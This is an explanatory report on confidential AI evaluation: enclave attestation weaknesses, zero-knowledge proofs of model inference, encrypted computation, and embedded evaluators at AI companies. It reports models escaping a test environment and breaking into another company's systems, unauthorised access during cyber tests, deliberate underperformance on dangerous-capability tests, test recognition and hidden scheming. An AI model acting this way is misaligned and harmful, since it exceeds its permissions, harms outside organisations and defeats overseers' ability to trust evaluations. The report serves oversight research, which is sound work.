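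Even a genuine report does not show where the enclave is, which matters more now that brief physical access to a server can be enough to defeat its protection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that when a user connects after checking an enclave's report, an attacker could redirect the connection to a compromised machine without the user's knowledge. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. Trask and colleagues tie the two together by putting the enclave's public key in the report, but they do not discuss this attack.

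### What "cryptographic" leaves out

Isaac and colleagues describe the Gemini enclave as a cryptographic "box", and Trask and colleagues say it provides "cryptographic guarantees". None of these attacks broke the mathematics behind the encryption and signatures. But the guarantee also depends on the chip's secrets staying inside it, the manufacturer protecting the keys it uses to certify chips, and the closed firmware having no serious flaws. An attacker who steals a genuine chip's signing key can produce a false report that passes every mathematical check. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this weakness because it does not depend on a secret stored in a chip.

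Trask and colleagues acknowledge that an enclave still requires trust, but they say the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break the enclave. This is too optimistic given the attacks published since 2025, because a cloud company could carry out several of them on its own servers without the chip maker's help. In the Gemini test, the cloud company also owned the model being tested.

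Moving the enclave to another company's cloud would protect the evaluator better, but it would put the developer's weights on a machine that a third party could attack. The weights are usually worth far more than the test questions, so developers are likely to insist on hosting the enclave themselves. A neutral data centre might satisfy both sides if it kept the server in a case that recorded any attempt to open it. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting co-hosted by the safety organisation FAR.AI, also identifies a need for such enclosures.

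The two sides could also run the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues observe that this makes the result more trustworthy, because people can rely on whichever manufacturer they trust. But it makes the secrets less safe, since an attacker needs to break only one enclave to steal them.

Enclaves still protect the questions much better than a promise not to keep them, especially against accidental leaks into training data. If the questions stay inside a properly configured enclave, someone has to attack the machine deliberately to get them. "Hardware-enforced" describes this protection more accurately than "cryptographic".

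### Evaluations still to be tried

Both OpenMined pilots sent fixed questions to a model and collected the answers. Evaluators who probe a model more deeply often change their methods as they learn. They could easily try new prompts, but under Trask and colleagues' procedure both sides would have to approve any new code. If each approval took as long as the one in 2024, ten revisions would require about four and a half hours of joint meetings.

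Model size is another obstacle. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each would fill at least 13 processors like the one in the Gemini test, and the enclave would have to protect the connections between them. The timing of messages on those connections might also reveal information about the model. *AViD Workshop 2026* concluded in May that current enclaves were generally unsuitable for the largest models, though the Tinfoil trial suggests that enclaves are becoming able to handle larger ones.

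Neither pilot included fine-tuning. Fine-tuning in an enclave would let the evaluator hide its training examples from the developer, which ordinary remote fine-tuning does not allow, and the altered copy of the model would disappear when the enclave shut down. But training usually takes much more memory than answering questions, and the two sides would need to add functions for changing weights to the allow-list.

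Activation analysis is harder to keep confidential because an evaluator normally needs to know something about the model's layers to write a useful probe, and the developer may want to hide those details. Trask and colleagues plan to use software that would let evaluators write probes without seeing the architecture. The developer would also need a strict limit on what a probe could send out. The Tinfoil trial read a large model's internals on encrypted hardware, but it did not test a case where a developer and an evaluator each had to protect a secret from the other.

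Long agent tasks conflict most directly with the design. An agent that searches the web or operates other computers needs outside connections, and questions or weights could leak through each one. Evaluators could put simulated websites and tools inside the enclave, but they would learn less about how the agent behaves in realistic conditions. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help contain advanced models, because if a model tampered with its weights or the software around it, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop. That would require the enclave to keep measuring its software as it ran, whereas their design measures the software as it loads.

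## Cryptographic proofs about hidden models

A developer can prove mathematically that a model it keeps secret gave a particular answer, and anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer. Enclaves do a similar job with far less computation, but their evidence depends on secrets stored in a chip, which these proofs don't need. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that makes such proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic built it with researchers from MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and the company StarkWare, and released it on 2 November.

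### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. To commit to secret data $w$, the developer picks a long random number $r$ and publishes the hash

$$C=H(w,r).$$

The commitment is "hiding" because nobody can work out $w$ from $C$, and "binding" because the developer cannot find different data that give the same hash. To open the commitment, the developer reveals $w$ and $r$, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches $C$.

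A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer prove a fact about the committed data without revealing it. In a standard example, Anna has coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. She wants to convince Ben of this without showing him the coloured map.

1. Anna swaps the three colours at random, so that red might become blue everywhere, and commits to each country's colour separately.
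2. Ben picks a border.
3. Anna opens the commitments for the two countries on either side of it, and Ben checks that their colours differ.
4. They repeat this many times, and Anna swaps the colours afresh each time.

If the map has 10 borders and Anna's colouring is faulty, Ben has at least a 1 in 10 chance of catching her in each round. Her chance of going undetected for 100 rounds is at most $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. If her colouring is correct, Ben sees only two different colours picked at random each time, so he learns nothing about the rest of the map.

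Anna's method has the three properties cryptographers ask for. An honest prover succeeds (completeness), a dishonest one almost always fails (soundness), and the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement (zero knowledge). Anna could cheat if she knew Ben's choices in advance. In practical systems, the prover computes the choices by hashing its own commitments, and it cannot control the hash's output. The proof is then a file that anyone can check later without talking to the prover.

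### What a proof of inference establishes

Let $W$ be the model's weights, $x$ the input, $y$ the output and $F$ the procedure for running the model. The developer has already published the commitment $C$, and now proves that

$$\exists\,W,r:\quad C=H(W,r)\ \text{ and }\ y=F(W,x).$$

In words, the weights in the envelope produce this output when given this input. Strictly, the developer proves that it *knows* such a $W$ and $r$, not just that they exist, because other data always match a short hash, even if nobody can find them.

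*NanoZK* (2026) lists the kinds of cheating that such a proof would expose. A provider might swap in a cheaper model, compress the weights more than it admits, or return a stored answer instead of running the model. At present, only contracts deter such cheating.

The verifier has to know $F$, so the proof normally reveals the model's architecture. The developer has to know $x$ because it runs the model. A proof therefore hides the weights from the verifier but not the test questions from the developer, so it provides only half of mutual confidentiality.

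Checking a proof can take much less work than running the model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that works roughly as follows. The prover records the computation's intermediate numbers in a long table, then encodes the table with an error-correcting code that doubles its length. Two tables that differ in a single entry disagree in at least half of their encoded positions, so a dishonest prover can't hide a small change. The prover then commits to the encoded table. Algebraic tests check that its entries obey the model's rules, and the verifier makes 153 random queries to the table.

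Models normally use rounded decimal numbers, which makes these proofs harder because the rounding can change with the software or with the number of requests a server handles together. A rounding difference can change one token, which can alter everything after it. Sable and FlashProve therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, so every correct run gives exactly the same result.

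### From small models to Llama 4 Maverick

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how a developer can prove a model's evaluation results without revealing its weights. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that requires no back-and-forth between prover and verifier. The developer commits to the weights, runs the model on a public dataset and proves that the committed weights produced the outputs. Anyone can then confirm the model's accuracy on that dataset or compare its error rates for different groups of people.

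*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to training. The developer commits to its dataset as well as its weights, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can then request a computation on the hidden data, such as a search for a copyrighted picture, and the developer returns the result with another proof. The system worked for image classifiers and simple recommender systems, but it too revealed the model's architecture.

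These methods required too much computation for large language models. Solberg reports that another 2024 system, zkLLM, produced proofs for models of up to 13 billion parameters, each in under 15 minutes. FlashProve handles a model about 30 times that size, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights are public. Maverick is a "mixture of experts", which uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for any one token. The prover's work depends mostly on the 17 billion figure.

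The developer first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that one H100 processor then proves about 111 tokens a second when it works on 24 requests together, finishing the batch in about 221 seconds. On a single request it proves only 17 tokens a second, so one full-length proof takes about a minute.

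Each FlashProve proof is 18.78 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in 21 seconds on a single processor thread, without AI hardware. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving took about 72 times as much processor time as ordinary use of the same model, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

FlashProve also uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that the protocol has the same three properties as Anna's method. It has two verifiers, a slow reference version in Lean and a C++ version for daily use, and they agreed on every test proof. But FlashProve does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

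The program that creates the proofs has no formal verification. This matters more to the developer than to the verifier, because a mistake in the program could leak information about the weights, but a sound verifier would still reject false proofs.

### What FlashProve leaves unchecked

By default, one FlashProve proof covers one output token. The developer supplies a text of up to 1,024 tokens, and the proof shows that the next token is the one the model scores highest. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but Solberg notes that its test is looser than requiring the highest score. More than one reply might pass, which would let a dishonest developer choose among them.

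FlashProve also does not check sampling, the random choice among likely tokens that most chatbots use. If a developer cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply, so a safety test could miss harmful text at the end. The limit of 1,024 tokens excludes most long reasoning traces and agent tasks.

The proved model differs slightly from the one people normally use. FlashProve started from a compressed release of Maverick, with weights stored in 4 bits, and converted it to whole numbers. The converted model's top-ranked next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions in two sets of texts. Nobody has reported how this affects Maverick's scores on ordinary benchmarks. Sable's results are mildly reassuring, because its version of Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model, differed from the original at 13.7 per cent of positions but lost only 1.4 points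 on a general-knowledge test.

Sable covers more of what a service does. One proof can include every token of a reply, along with the random sampling and the decision to stop, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. Solberg recommends it for auditors of models whose weights are already public.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a way to prove ordinary decimal arithmetic and random sampling while hiding the weights. It sets rounding rules for each operation instead of requiring whole numbers. In trials on five models, the rules wrongly rejected none of about 3.8 million blocks and rows of calculations. The trials show that honest developers would pass, but not how much a dishonest one could change within the permitted rounding.

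### The bill for a 10-million-token benchmark

The cost of proving a benchmark depends heavily on how many output tokens each proof covers. The table uses FlashProve's batch speed, an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for the H100 and its host computer, and 21 seconds to check each proof. It also assumes that shorter texts take as long to prove as full ones.

| Benchmark | Proofs | Time on one H100 | Rental | Size of proofs | Checking time, one thread |
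|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens of multiple-choice questions, about 1,000 tokens each, with one-token answers | 9,766 | 25 hours | $75 | 183 GB | 57 hours |
| 10 million tokens of written answers, 512 tokens each after a question of equal length, under the looser test | 19,531 | 50 hours | $150 | 367 GB | 114 hours |
| The same written answers, with the strict test for every token | 10 million | 2.9 years | $77,000 | 188 TB | 6.7 years |

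The default setting suits multiple-choice tests because each answer is a single token, and $75 is a trivial expense for a developer. The 72-fold overhead is tolerable for an occasional audit, since running the questions without proofs would take only about 21 minutes of processor time. The verifier can check 24 proofs at once on 24 threads, which would cut the time from 57 hours to about two and a half.

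The strict test for long answers requires a thousand times more work for each stretch of text the length of a question, mostly because each proof repeats nearly all the text covered by the one before. It would also use about 60 per cent of the requests that one commitment covers. Once the remaining requests were used, the developer would have to make a new commitment, and the verifier would want evidence that it contained the same weights.

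These prices are for Maverick. A model that uses more parameters per token would cost more to prove, and a public service that proved every answer would need about 70 times as many processors. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes another approach, in which someone independently repeats the computation. This takes much less work than a proof, but whoever repeats it needs a copy of the weights.

### Computing on encrypted data

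People sometimes confuse these proofs with two methods of computing on data that stay secret. In homomorphic encryption, the evaluator encrypts its questions, the developer runs the model on the encrypted text without being able to read it, and the evaluator decrypts the answers. In multi-party computation, two or more organisations split the secrets into random-looking pieces and compute on them together, so no single organisation sees the whole.

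Both methods can hide the questions from the developer, which a proof of inference cannot do. But in their basic forms, neither proves that the developer used the right model. A developer that runs a cheaper model on the encrypted questions returns an encrypted answer that looks equally valid. An evaluator who wanted both secrecy and correctness would normally need a proof as well. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes protocols that work with either method and use the secrecy itself to provide evidence of correctness with little extra computation. The underlying private computation is still required, and it remains computationally intensive.

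That computation is very slow. In *PUMA*, Dong and colleagues (2023) used three computers to run LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and needed about five minutes for each token. At that rate, 10 million tokens would take about 95 years. In *THOR*, Moon and colleagues (2024) used homomorphic encryption to run BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters, on 128 tokens in about 10.4 minutes on a single GPU. These figures are two or three years old, and both models are much smaller than Maverick. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still describes the overhead of both methods as significant, and says that messages between the parties account for much of the overhead of multi-party computation.

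Either method would therefore cost much more than an enclave for a confidential evaluation of a frontier model. They could be practical for small tasks, such as applying a secret scoring rule to a few hundred answers.

### What each method assumes

All of these methods assume something beyond correct software. Usually it is that a certain mathematical problem is too hard to solve.

| Method | Main assumption | Effect of the November 2026 lattice results |
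|---|---|---|
| FlashProve and Sable | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash | None |
| *NanoZK* and zkLLM | Discrete logarithms, or closely related problems, are hard | None, though a large quantum computer would break the assumption |
| Homomorphic encryption | Problems about structured lattices are hard | Possibly serious for some schemes |
| Three-party computation, as in *PUMA* | No two of the three parties collude, and all follow the protocol | None on the core method |

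A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers build codes that rely on the difficulty of finding certain points in it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm, found by one of its Claude models, for certain problems about structured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the algorithm does not break the two main US lattice-based standards, though the panel expects the attack to improve.

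Homomorphic encryption also mostly relies on structured lattices, but with different settings, so the panel's conclusion about the standards does not automatically cover it. Anyone who plans to use it to protect long-term secrets should ask for a separate analysis. An attacker would need a large quantum computer to break the encryption, but could record encrypted questions now and decrypt them once such a machine exists. Weights or questions that will be out of date in a few years are at less risk.

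Someone with a quantum computer able to compute discrete logarithms could forge NanoZK proofs, so verifiers would have to stop accepting new ones. A proof that a verifier checked and dated before such computers existed would still be good evidence. FlashProve avoids the problem because it uses only hash functions, which cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers.

### A proved score of 90 per cent

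If a developer publishes a commitment to a model and proves that the committed model answered 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly, a verifier who checks the proofs can be almost certain that the arithmetic is right. The proofs don't settle several other questions that matter to the developer's customers.

The proofs would be just as valid if the test were poor, with easy questions or mistakes in the answer key. The developer might also have committed to 20 versions of the model and published only the best result. An evaluator can prevent this by requiring a single commitment before it chooses the questions. If another model grades the written answers, the evaluator needs to trust that model or ask for proofs of its grading as well.

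Tests of dangerous abilities raise a further difficulty because the developer wants a low score. If the model deliberately underperforms, the developer can give a valid proof of a score that understates the model's abilities. The evaluator could ask for proofs of answers from a version without safeguards, or from one fine-tuned at the evaluator's request. Each version would need its own commitment and evidence of how the developer made it from the original.

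Customers may also be using a different model from the committed one, the same problem that Huawei's reviewers had with equipment. A proof covers only the answers it was generated for, so a developer could prove its test results with one model and serve another. Customers could guard against this by demanding proofs for a random selection of ordinary answers, much as South and colleagues suggested. If 1 per cent of answers came from a different model, the chance that 300 random checks would all miss those answers is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 per cent. FlashProve could produce 300 full-length proofs in about 46 minutes on one H100.

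For this to work, the developer must not know beforehand which answers it will have to prove, and the verifier must treat a refusal as a failure. The public service would also have to use the whole-number version of the model, without random sampling, until something like Song's design is ready. Anthropic suggests that regulators could use such proofs to ensure that providers serve only approved models. Random checks could support that for public services, but they would not reveal a different model that the developer's own staff use, because outsiders would have none of its answers to challenge. The proof also does not cover a filter that blocks harmful answers, unless the developer includes the filter in $F$.

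If the developer publishes its commitment before the evaluator writes the test questions, the committed weights cannot have learned from those questions, and no proof about training is needed. However, the developer sees the questions when it runs them, so the evaluator can't safely reuse them for the next model. In a design that also hides the developer's standing instructions to the model, as Song's does, the developer must commit to those instructions before the test too. Otherwise it could put the answers in them.

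An older benchmark is much harder to protect, because the developer could have trained on it years ago. The verifier would need a proof about the training data. *ZKPROV* (2025) offers part of this by proving that an answer came from a model trained on a dataset an authority has approved. To rule out leakage, the verifier would also need to know that the developer trained the model on nothing else. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' method can show this for small models, and an auditor could then search the committed data for the test questions. But a search for exact copies would miss reworded or translated questions.

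Nobody has done this for a frontier model. If proofs of training had the same 72-fold overhead as FlashProve, a training run that cost $50 million would cost about $3.6 billion to prove. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that research groups are working on proofs of narrower facts, such as how much compute a developer used for training. Until proofs of training become affordable, a verifier who wants to rule out training on the test should write new questions after the developer has committed.

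## Evaluators working inside AI companies

Evaluators have begun to work inside AI companies to find out what staff do with a model before its release and how they respond when it misbehaves. A cryptographic proof can show which model gave an answer, but it can't show either of these things. In what GovAI calls an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to the developer's internal systems, staff and documents, much as employees doing similar work would. They usually work in the developer's offices, though they could work remotely.

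An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for weeks or months, but answers to an outside organisation and reports to people outside the company. The evaluator has time to follow up on something unexpected, whereas a site visit lasts a few days at most and the host largely decides what the visitor sees. A worker on secondment also gets a desk and a company account, but does the host's work under the host's managers.

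Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside the largest American banks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The comparison fits the evaluators' daily work better than their legal position, because the law requires banks to admit examiners, while an AI company chooses whether to invite evaluators and whether to invite them back.

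### From a three-week trial to the September pledges

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic. The evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's internal systems. METR thought at least one would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

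The next assessment took place after OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could question OpenAI's staff about the records and ask for more complete ones. But they could not query the model involved or directly examine the infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

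In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis, whatever its rivals did. On 12 September Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to his company. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the idea in general terms.

### Does testing the finished model come too late?

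Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A fourth comes from Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). The full argument runs:

1. A model can do serious damage while the developer's own staff are using it, often long before release.
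2. The danger depends as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.
3. A finished model may recognise a test and behave better during it.
4. Signs of a dangerous model may appear during training and be hidden by the end.
5. Outside testing therefore requires evaluators with the same access as employees, from training onwards.

Recent incidents strongly support the point about internal use. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so a test of the finished product would have come too late. Anthropic has disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents are good reasons to test models earlier, but evaluators can do some of this testing from outside the company. METR has already tested developers' internal models through a remote interface.

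Procedures are harder to examine remotely. A developer could build a copy of its internal set-up for outsiders, but according to GovAI, the real systems change constantly and outsiders would struggle to check whether the copy matched. Outsiders can still learn a lot from documents. METR's reviewers read the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report before they had employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that examples in that version convinced them that some risks were higher than the public version suggested.

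If models recognise tests, evaluators have a reason to study how models behave in ordinary work as well. Evaluators inside a company can read records of the ordinary tasks that staff gave a model. They still need to know how the company selected the records.

The claim about training is more speculative. Apollo Research is worried about scheming, in which a model hides from its developer that it is pursuing its own goals. It reasons that a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses well when to scheme and people cannot understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. A half-trained version might still reveal its scheming. The developer might also remove the evidence by accident. If staff notice alarming reasoning during training and add examples of nicer reasoning, the finished model may look safer than it is.

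Apollo Research says it is very uncertain about this. Nobody has yet seen a model of this kind emerge outside experiments, so nobody knows how well the tests would work. Apollo Research argues that a plausible danger is enough to justify looking, which is persuasive for the less demanding checks. A developer could start by running an outsider's tests on intermediate versions of its model. The outsider would not need to be on site, but the developer would see the tests. The developer could also fairly easily share a log of what staff changed after each warning sign. The training data are much more sensitive, and Apollo Research suggests starting with a small part of them or with data from an old training run.

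These premises make a good case for earlier and wider access, but the reasons for working on site are more practical. GovAI expects embedded evaluators to get answers to follow-up questions more easily, and to notice when what they see differs from what they have been told.

### Theft, cost, capture and goodwill

Having evaluators work inside a company changes the risk of theft but may not increase it overall. A remote evaluator needs login details that an intruder could steal, whereas an evaluator on site can work on the developer's own devices. But people in an office overhear conversations and see things unrelated to their work. Limits on outgoing data can protect training data, but they don't stop an evaluator from remembering a new training method. Apollo Research says the usual protection for such secrets is a nondisclosure agreement.

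GovAI also recommends cooling-off periods, during which a former evaluator may not join a rival developer. American law has a related rule for certain senior bank examiners, who must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. GovAI argues that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could pose less risk than an employee who is free to go straight to a competitor.

The developer's staff have to set up accounts for the evaluators, vet them and answer their questions. The arrangement may strain evaluation groups more, because few organisations can do this work and a team inside one company isn't available to test another's models. Apollo Research argues that an assessment during training need not delay a release, but it doubts that developers would get much help with debugging, since their own engineers know the systems better. Developers therefore have less commercial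 reason to invite evaluators.

Embedding evaluators in an AI company depends on the company's goodwill. A company that admits them may face embarrassment or legal trouble over what they find. GovAI cites, for example, a federal court's order that Capital One, an American bank, hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A rival that admits nobody avoids that risk, and embedding can't stop a company with something to hide from keeping evaluators out.

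Capture is harder to see from outside. Evaluators who spend months among the people they assess may come to share their assumptions, or avoid a quarrel so that the company invites them back. Money can add to the pressure. Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Accenture could easily survive losing the evaluation contract, but a damaging report would cast doubt on a product its staff rely on.

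Anthropic agrees that the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, but says neither source exists yet. It plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a six-person team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. The team members work on company hardware in Anthropic's offices and have roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff.

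春夏冬 reports that Anthropic withholds a few defined categories of information from evaluators, including customers' data, legally privileged communications and the architecture of its models. Anthropic explains that it withholds architecture because evaluators also work with other companies, a leak would be damaging, and architecture usually matters little to a risk assessment. If it does matter, someone at Anthropic can approve an exception.

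Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. This rule is generous because employees can mention problems that nobody has written down. In return, the team must not share what it learns with the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents the team's six members from freely asking their own colleagues to check their reasoning.

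METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic keeps the right to make redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic removed it.

Anthropic has three levels of access for evaluators, and only METR has reached the highest. At the lowest, Anthropic decides what an evaluator needs for one narrow investigation. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026), Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. A month later, it said all its partners except METR were at an early stage, with less information and weaker publication rights. Accenture's work, led by its AI business Faculty, is to include testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest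 at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, has so far reviewed documents. For its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, it received the unredacted report and 110 pages of additional material. Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. SecureBio is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report, and Anthropic may give it broader access afterwards.

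Anthropic says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It is discussing trials in which METR and other non-profits would pay for some embedded work themselves. This would make them more financially independent, but only organisations with generous donors could afford it for long.

### OpenAI's pilots

In November 2025, OpenAI said that by default it gave outside testers models intended for release, with deeper access where a test required it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internals of models). Depending on the assessment, they may see source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and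 technical documents.

The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and host | Team and duration | What the team can reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, continuing | Most internal tools and systems | No customer data or legally privileged material, and normally no model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models and training versions, related data and records, and some researchers | OpenAI sets the scope and approves the staff they may talk to |
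| Transluce at OpenAI | Part of its staff, six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their reasoning traces, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI decides on every request for more |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | In the first, samples of models and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | The first assessment covers only that run |
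| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers, for a continuing collaboration | Model internals | The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic lists what METR may not see, whereas OpenAI lists what each evaluator may see. The difference matters most when an evaluator finds something unexpected. At Anthropic, the METR team can normally investigate at once, unless the material is in an excluded category. At OpenAI, an evaluator may have to explain what it suspects and ask permission to look further. GovAI recommends a middle course, in which the developer grants any request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and tells the evaluator that reason.

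The OpenAI pilots are still much larger than the early trials. If all six members of Apollo Research's team work full time, they will spend about 100 person-weeks at OpenAI, compared with three in METR's first trial at Anthropic.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Each team member needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. This gives the company under examination a veto over appointments, which the government held at Huawei's British centre. Screening is a reasonable precaution, but OpenAI could also use it to exclude a critic unless it has to give reasons that someone else can check.

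Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and a place to work. If the two disagree about access, Transluce can appeal from its contact at OpenAI to the executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or it can go to the committee directly. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse requests lightly.

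OpenAI's general rules for the pilots also cover conflict disclosures, cool-off periods and disputes. The rules on conversations with employees are among the strictest. Apollo Research may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. It can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. The confirmation rule has some merit, because employees can be mistaken. But an employee worried about a manager's decision is unlikely to tell Apollo Research if OpenAI has to be involved.

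Neither developer's terms do much to keep the evaluators' own tests secret. Transluce may use some of its own tools and tests, but it will run them on OpenAI's equipment, where OpenAI could probably see them. Even evaluators who mainly read records may not want the developer to know which ones they will ask for next.

### Altman's promise and the critics

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar criticism from others. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She also objected that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

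The messages are important because they show what employees tell one another when no evaluator is asking. An evaluator could compare them with the official account of an incident. The messages also contain product plans, personal remarks and other material unrelated to safety, so OpenAI has some reason to be cautious. It could give evaluators access to only the channels relevant to each assessment.

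Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act without compulsion. But he argued that the pilots did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its pledge under the White House Accord, an agreement between AI companies and the US government, and did not mention Altman's stronger commitment. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company was retreating from it, though he hoped the pilots would lead to fuller access.

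Mowshowitz also thought that Goodfire's role resembled contract work. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is mildly reassuring about Goodfire's motives, but a possible buyer still has an unusual kind of influence over the company that examines it.

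OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that evaluators were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI added that evaluators could ask to speak to employees it had not pre-approved. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four priority areas and seven principles for assessors that OpenAI published in September, including time to fix problems before publication.

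The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's terms are narrower than Anthropic's, since Anthropic lacked them too. A better defence is that OpenAI admitted four organisations at once, and each additional organisation increases the risk of leaks. OpenAI and Transluce also plan to follow the six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access. If they do, the criticism will be much weaker.

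Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a study of OpenAI's models during training, testing and internal use. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the work. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI treated the study as covering "one part of one model's training." Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

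The evaluators had hoped to learn whether OpenAI's models could secretly act against users and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. Researchers at Nightingale said that the limits might prevent a definitive answer. With access to one part of a model's training, Apollo Research could still find a serious problem there, which could disprove a claim that training was sound. But if it found nothing, it could not rule out problems in the rest of the training, and it would learn little about how employees use the model. The limits therefore weaken a reassuring result more than an alarming one. Under its agreement, Apollo Research can at least tell the public which questions it could not answer.

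### Compared with IV&V teams

An independent verification and validation (IV&V) team may also work at a contractor's site, but it gets its access through the customer, while evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI get theirs from the company they are examining.

Evaluators that take no fee, such as Transluce, come closest to independent verification and validation (IV&V) in financial independence. Accenture is furthest from it. Managerial independence is more mixed. METR will set its own priorities when it examines a training run at OpenAI, but the agreement limits the first assessment to that run. An IV&V team has more freedom to examine things the developer would prefer it not to.

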